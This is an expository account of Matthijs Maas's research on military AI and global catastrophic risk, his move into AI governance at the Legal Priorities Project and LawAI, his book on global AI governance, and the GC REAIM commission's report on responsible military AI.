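At CSER, Maas turned to how much harm military AI could do. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) criticized earlier research for mostly drawing analogies with other technologies, and cited Maas's own article as one example. They asked whether existing or near-term systems could themselves cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least one million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years.

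Maas and colleagues first considered swarms of small armed drones that find and kill people without human direction. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had estimated that such drones might cost 100 dollars each. If half of them succeeded, and delivering them doubled the cost, an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost 40 million dollars. They compared this with estimates for nuclear weapons, such as 48.5 million dollars for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. They concluded that swarms looked less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though "not dramatically so".

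They also doubted that enough capable drones would be produced. A 2019 forecast expected armed forces to buy about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Drones small enough to build by the billion would probably lack the range and power to kill on a large scale. Maas and colleagues therefore judged that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, whether states or terrorists used them. They saw possible exceptions in drones that deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and in governments' use of swarms for mass repression or genocide.

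The production argument is the weaker of the two. On Aguirre's assumptions, an attack that killed a million people would need two million drones. People bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, and the chapter concedes that such an attack could become feasible if commercial factories switched to weapons. The 2019 forecast is now out of date, because both sides in the war in Ukraine have come to build small attack drones by the million each year, most of them flown by human pilots. The chapter's doubts about political will, delivery and the appeal of existing weapons do not depend on the forecast.

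### AI and nuclear escalation

Maas and colleagues were more worried about AI in or around nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons easily meet their threshold: the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. The question is whether AI makes such a war more likely, and they described six ways in which it could:

1. Armed forces could let AI authorise a launch, or choose the targets once a leader has ordered one. A false alarm or accident could then lead to war.
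2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to decide. Exaggerated beliefs about an enemy's AI could have the same effect, even if the enemy had never deployed it.
3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. Disinformation made with AI could mislead decision-makers, and a third party could use it to provoke a war between two nuclear states.
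5. Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems. The victim might blame the wrong state, or mistake an attack on conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear ones.
6. AI could make nuclear weapons easier to find, for example by helping naval drones to track submarines. A state might then strike first because it expected to succeed.

The chapter uses four types of escalation, distinguished by the strategic studies scholar James Johnson, to explain how these dangers lead to war. Intentional escalation is a deliberate step taken for advantage. Inadvertent escalation follows from wrong information, and catalytic escalation from the actions of a third party. Accidental escalation results from a failure of people and machines, without a properly informed decision to launch. One use of AI can lead to several of these. For example, a drone that follows a submarine might tempt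 its owner to attack, frighten the other side or send back false data.

Handing launch decisions to AI is the most dramatic of the six, but Maas and colleagues found few states interested in it. American officials had ruled it out, and Chinese programmes did not appear to focus on it. The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial precedent. It could launch a nuclear strike almost automatically if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, although it kept a few human operators. The less direct dangers are harder to rule out, since a government that forbids AI to launch missiles may still use it in intelligence, cyber operations or the electricity supply.

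The paper presents all six as hypothetical and does not estimate how likely any of them is. Its assessment of swarms includes checkable cost and production figures. It treats nuclear escalation as the greater concern, based on plausible mechanisms and the known destructiveness of the weapons. The danger has not receded since the paper was written. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes AI as arriving while the United States, China and Russia all seek to upgrade their nuclear arsenals.

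The chapter cites the 2017 report once, in its opening paragraphs, to support the statement that military AI extends far beyond "killer robots", with uses "from logistics to cyberwarfare, and from communications to training". De Spiegeleire and colleagues had made the same point, but the chapter does not take its threshold or its escalation scenarios from them. It cites Maas's 2019 article four times, for more specific claims, such as that states can sometimes restrain military technology and that automated safety systems can increase risk.

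### From buying AI to restraining it

De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote for the defence ministry of a small state and used the option space to show where it might invest. In their chapter, Maas and colleagues present smaller forces mainly as a possible source of danger. They warn that even imperfect AI could be disruptive in the hands of smaller militaries or non-state groups, and mention a debate over whether small states could use swarms to kill as many as 100,000 people.

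The three works also do not develop the report's best-known recommendation, that defence organisations should start thinking about superintelligence. Maas's paper on accidents concentrates on narrow AI, and the chapter describes general AI as important but outside its direct focus.

The 2017 report expressed doubt that existing governments could keep pace with AI and suggested that new institutions might emerge. This may have influenced Maas's work at CSER, where he studied how to design institutions that could adapt as the technology changed. But three people wrote the report, and it is unclear which of them wrote that passage. When Maas explained to CSER how he came to specialise in AI governance, he credited his work with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and with a research network at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

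Sweijs, another author of the 2017 report, also moved towards governance. He co-wrote a 2020 HCSS study of how to govern autonomous weapons, which the chapter also cites. The chapter lists Turchin and Denkenberger's work on military AI among the few earlier studies of the subject by researchers on global catastrophic risk. That work had used the 2017 report as background, and five years later it helped to define the problem Maas was studying.

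## Maas at the Legal Priorities Project and on the military AI commission

After CSER, Maas moved to the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that tried to identify the legal questions that matter most for humanity's future. CSER lists him as the project's senior research fellow for law and AI and its head of AI research. His work there focused on "theories of change" for long-term AI governance, meaning accounts of how research or a policy would lead to a better outcome.

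### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and launched the Legal Priorities Project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* gives 2020 as the founding year and traces the idea to a Harvard group of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. An older version of the EA Forum entry describes the project's aim as legal research to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. The 2017 report's advice to start thinking about superintelligence would have seemed unremarkable to these colleagues.

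The project's researchers worked on pandemic preparedness and the design of institutions before they concluded that AI was the most important legal problem of their time and found little rigorous legal research on it. They dropped their other subjects and renamed the organisation the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The name probably changed in autumn 2023, since Maas and José Jaime Villalobos published a review of international AI institutions under the old name on 22 September, and Maas's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), dated November, appeared under the new one. Maas had therefore joined by that September.

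Maas is still a senior research fellow. LawAI's *Dr Matthijs M. Maas* lists his subjects as the design of international institutions for AI, AI's effect on international law, and laws that can adapt to new technology, but does not list military AI. LawAI's three teams work on American law and policy, European Union law and longer-term research, and none specialises in defence.

### A map of the field

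Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* is a literature review that sorts research on governing advanced AI into three categories:

- **Problem-clarifying research** asks what governments and companies are facing. It covers how AI may develop and how dangerous it may be, who is likely to build and use it, and when rules are likely to work. It also draws lessons from history, theory and war games.
- **Option-identifying research** asks who could do something about the problem. It lists the people and organisations with power over AI, the "levers" each of them holds, and the ways in which others might influence them.
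- **Prescriptive research** recommends what to do. Its proposals include licences for developers, pauses in development and new international institutions.

The order matters because disagreements about policy often begin as disagreements about the problem. Someone who expects a few companies to build dangerous systems soon will favour different rules from someone who expects slow progress by many developers. Maas calls these underlying facts "strategic parameters", and he found that most research in the field had tried to establish them, with much less work on concrete proposals. He also estimated that his review covered at most about 70 per cent of the research on many of its questions, partly because much of it was unpublished.

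The review covers much more than the 2017 report, which has three tiers of AI and a single survey of researchers. It lists a dozen terms for advanced AI and ten possible routes to it. Its evidence on timing includes surveys, the history of economic growth, the record of past predictions and interest rates in financial markets. A companion report, LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, groups definitions by whether they are meant for describing a technology, understanding its effects on society or writing a regulation.

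The review's second category differs in purpose from the option space of 2017, despite their apparent similarity. The option space showed a defence ministry where to invest, while Maas's review covers how AI laboratories, chip suppliers, states and standards bodies could govern AI. LawAI also uses the phrase in its operating principles, where it promises to "clarify the option space" when a legal question is not yet ready for an answer. This is not evidence of the report's influence, because policy researchers of every kind use the term.

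### *Architectures of Global AI Governance*

Oxford University Press published Maas's first book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, in 2025. According to LawAI's abstract, the book argues that governance must keep up with changes in how people use AI and how it affects them, in international law as AI alters it, and in the politics of the institutions that deal with AI, and that approaches that ignore these changes will be too static. Change was already a theme of his doctoral work at Copenhagen, as the title of his 2020 thesis shows.

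*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains that Maas wants regulators to concentrate on changes in society and not on the technology itself. He divides AI into a "stack" of four levels: computing techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications people build with them, and the effects on behaviour and power. A rule aimed at computing techniques can easily miss those effects. The same image-recognition technique, for instance, can sort holiday photographs or pick out a target.

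Such rules also become outdated quickly. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas mentions the American threshold for what counted as a "supercomputer". Officials revised it six times between 1991 and 2001, raising it more than 400-fold, from 195 million to 85 billion theoretical operations per second.

Maas argues that a regulator should ask what kind of problem a system creates, rather than what the system is. He distinguishes six kinds: ethical challenges, security threats, risks to physical safety, changes in the structure of society, benefits that require cooperation, and disruption of governance. Rayón-Viña considers this the most interesting part of the framework but doubts that many public administrations have the staff to apply it.

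In the book's account, AI disrupts legal governance in three ways. It can create gaps and grey areas that force lawmakers to develop new rules. It can displace existing legal practices by automating them. It can also help to destroy a body of law, either because states cannot agree on how to update it or because someone uses AI to exploit its weaknesses. Cyberweapons show why updating the law is difficult, since they leave no clear physical trace for an inspector to find. In his comments on the book, Maas says that states should automate only uncontested parts of international law, and he warns that data poisoning could deceive an automated system.

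The remaining part of the argument concerns institutions. AI touches on human rights, trade, aviation, telecommunications and security, and each already has its own treaties and organisations. Political scientists call such an overlapping set of institutions a "regime complex". Maas does not expect one world authority to replace it, and thinks that a system with several centres can adapt faster and is harder for one interest to capture. Critics reply that powerful states can shop around for the forum that suits them. Maas's method for dealing with the complex has five steps:

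1. Ask where a new set of rules would come from and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the institutions that already exist.
3. Track whether they are becoming more fragmented or more integrated.
4. Assess what this does to their effectiveness and legitimacy.
5. Design ways to make the whole system more coherent and resilient.

Rayón-Viña's main criticism is that the book has too little about power. Companies and states that benefit from secrecy or speed have few reasons to accept restraint, and Maas does not explain in detail what would persuade them. This problem is especially serious for military AI, where secrecy and speed are often goals.

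In the book, Maas describes in detail the new institutions that the 2017 report only mentioned, but he bases his account on technology law, research on global governance and the history of other technologies. Neither LawAI's abstract nor Rayón-Viña's review mentions the 2017 report. A citation in the book would by itself be weak evidence of influence, since the first chapter alone has at least 293 footnotes.

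Military AI remains one of the book's subjects. Security threats are among the six kinds of problem it covers, and Maas considers whether a community of experts could help bring about arms control for military AI, a question he took up in his 2019 article. His latest work appears to have moved further from weapons. LawAI lists a research article, *Treaty-Following AI* (December 2025), and the proceedings of a workshop (published in May 2026) on "law-following AI", the idea that developers should design AI agents to obey the law.

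### The commission on military AI

Maas's formal link with HCSS resumed through the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs launched the commission at a summit in The Hague in 2023 to connect the diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and engineers who were working separately on military AI. At that summit, 58 states endorsed a call to action on military AI. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that 63 states endorsed.

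HCSS served as the commission's secretariat. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's main report, names Tim Sweijs as scientific adviser and Maas as one of 31 members of an expert advisory group. De Spiegeleire, their co-author on the 2017 report, is not among the people listed.

Maas's role gave him no formal say over the text. The chair, former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners are solely responsible for the report, which does not necessarily reflect the experts' views. The commissioners include Cummings and Horowitz, who were writing about military AI at about the same time as the HCSS team, and Horowitz also sat on the drafting committee. The commissioners thank three experts, though not Maas, for sustained work on the drafts, and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) credits another, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, with helping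 to shape the report.

HCSS lists Maas as a "GC REAIM Expert" and mentions that he once worked at the organization. He had other credentials for the post by then. An earlier biography, LawAI's *Dr Matthijs Maas*, lists him in the consultative network of the United Nations advisory body on AI.

### "Responsibility by design"

The commission's central idea is that responsibility for a military AI system begins long before anyone uses it. The commission divides a system's life into nine stages, from the first decision about its purpose, through development, purchase, testing and training, to its use and retirement. At each stage, someone has to make sure the system can comply with law and ethics. A commander who receives a recommendation during a battle may have no time to question it and could become a "rubber stamper". Designers and trainers have to prevent this before the system is used.

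Five core recommendations follow:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, supported by training and rigorous testing.
4. Set up a permanent international dialogue that includes states, armed forces, companies and civil society.
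5. Create a central network of experts to help states build up their knowledge and capacity.

The nuclear recommendation is the most specific, but the commissioners weaken it by explaining that states could pursue it through either an international agreement or national policy declarations, which governments can usually withdraw. None of the five recommendations would ban weapons that select their own targets.

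To decide where rules are most urgent, the commissioners compared military uses of AI by how far they differ from civilian uses, whether failure could kill people, how much they depend on machine learning, and whether an error could spread to other systems. They judged the most urgent areas to be command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and their platforms, and cyber and information operations. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, cite the commission's report for its attention to context but go further, arguing that regulators should largely stop discussing "AI" and instead name the particular systems they mean.

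### The two reports compared

The two reports have almost opposite priorities. De Spiegeleire and colleagues looked for promising investments beyond the armed forces, whereas the commissioners concentrate on core military activity because they are looking for danger. Both groups thought the debate had paid too much attention to autonomous weapons, but many other writers on military AI had made the same complaint.

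The 2017 report favoured close ties between defence organisations and large technology companies, but the commissioners warn that companies' control of data, models and cloud computing could weaken states' authority. They also warn that countries without their own AI could become dependent on those that have it, which is a serious objection to the 2017 advice to buy expensive systems from larger allies. The commissioners still want military AI to follow tested civilian practice where possible.

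The recommendations on dialogue are closer, since both would bring in people from outside government to discuss legal and ethical questions. The 2017 report proposed that a defence organisation start this conversation within its own ecosystem, whereas the commissioners want a permanent international forum. It could grow out of a yearly summit and eventually be housed in the United Nations.

The commission treats superintelligence more cautiously than De Spiegeleire and colleagues, who gave it a separate recommendation. The commissioners discuss general AI and existential risk in a short box, call loss-of-control scenarios "speculative", and mention neither subject in their core recommendations. Elsewhere they are more concrete than the 2017 report. They note a fear that general AI could expose nuclear-armed submarines to attack, and point out that talk of a race for general AI can unsettle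 relations between states even if nobody builds it.

The commission's notes give little reason to trace any of this to the 2017 report. None of the 199 notes to the introduction and the sections on technology, military uses and risks cites it. For "responsibility by design", the commissioners cite other work, including Yasmin Afina's research on building the laws of war into targeting systems. They do cite the chapter on global catastrophic risk that Maas wrote with colleagues at Cambridge, to support the point that AI brings new uncertainties into nuclear decisions.

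### How governments responded

Ministries from six countries (Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain) commented on drafts of the commission's report before its publication on 24 September 2025. Three weeks later, the commission presented it at a side event during the UN General Assembly's annual disarmament debate. According to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' account of the event, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warmly welcomed the report. She urged member states to consider which recommendations they could take forward, and drew particular attention to human control of nuclear weapons.

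At the same event, the Dutch disarmament ambassador said that the Netherlands had tabled a new draft resolution on military AI in the General Assembly. The resolution followed earlier UN work on the subject, so the commission's report was not its only source. The UN Secretary-General had also recommended a permanent dialogue much like the commission's. Dutch support is weak evidence that the report was persuasive, because the Dutch government had founded the commission and commented on its drafts.
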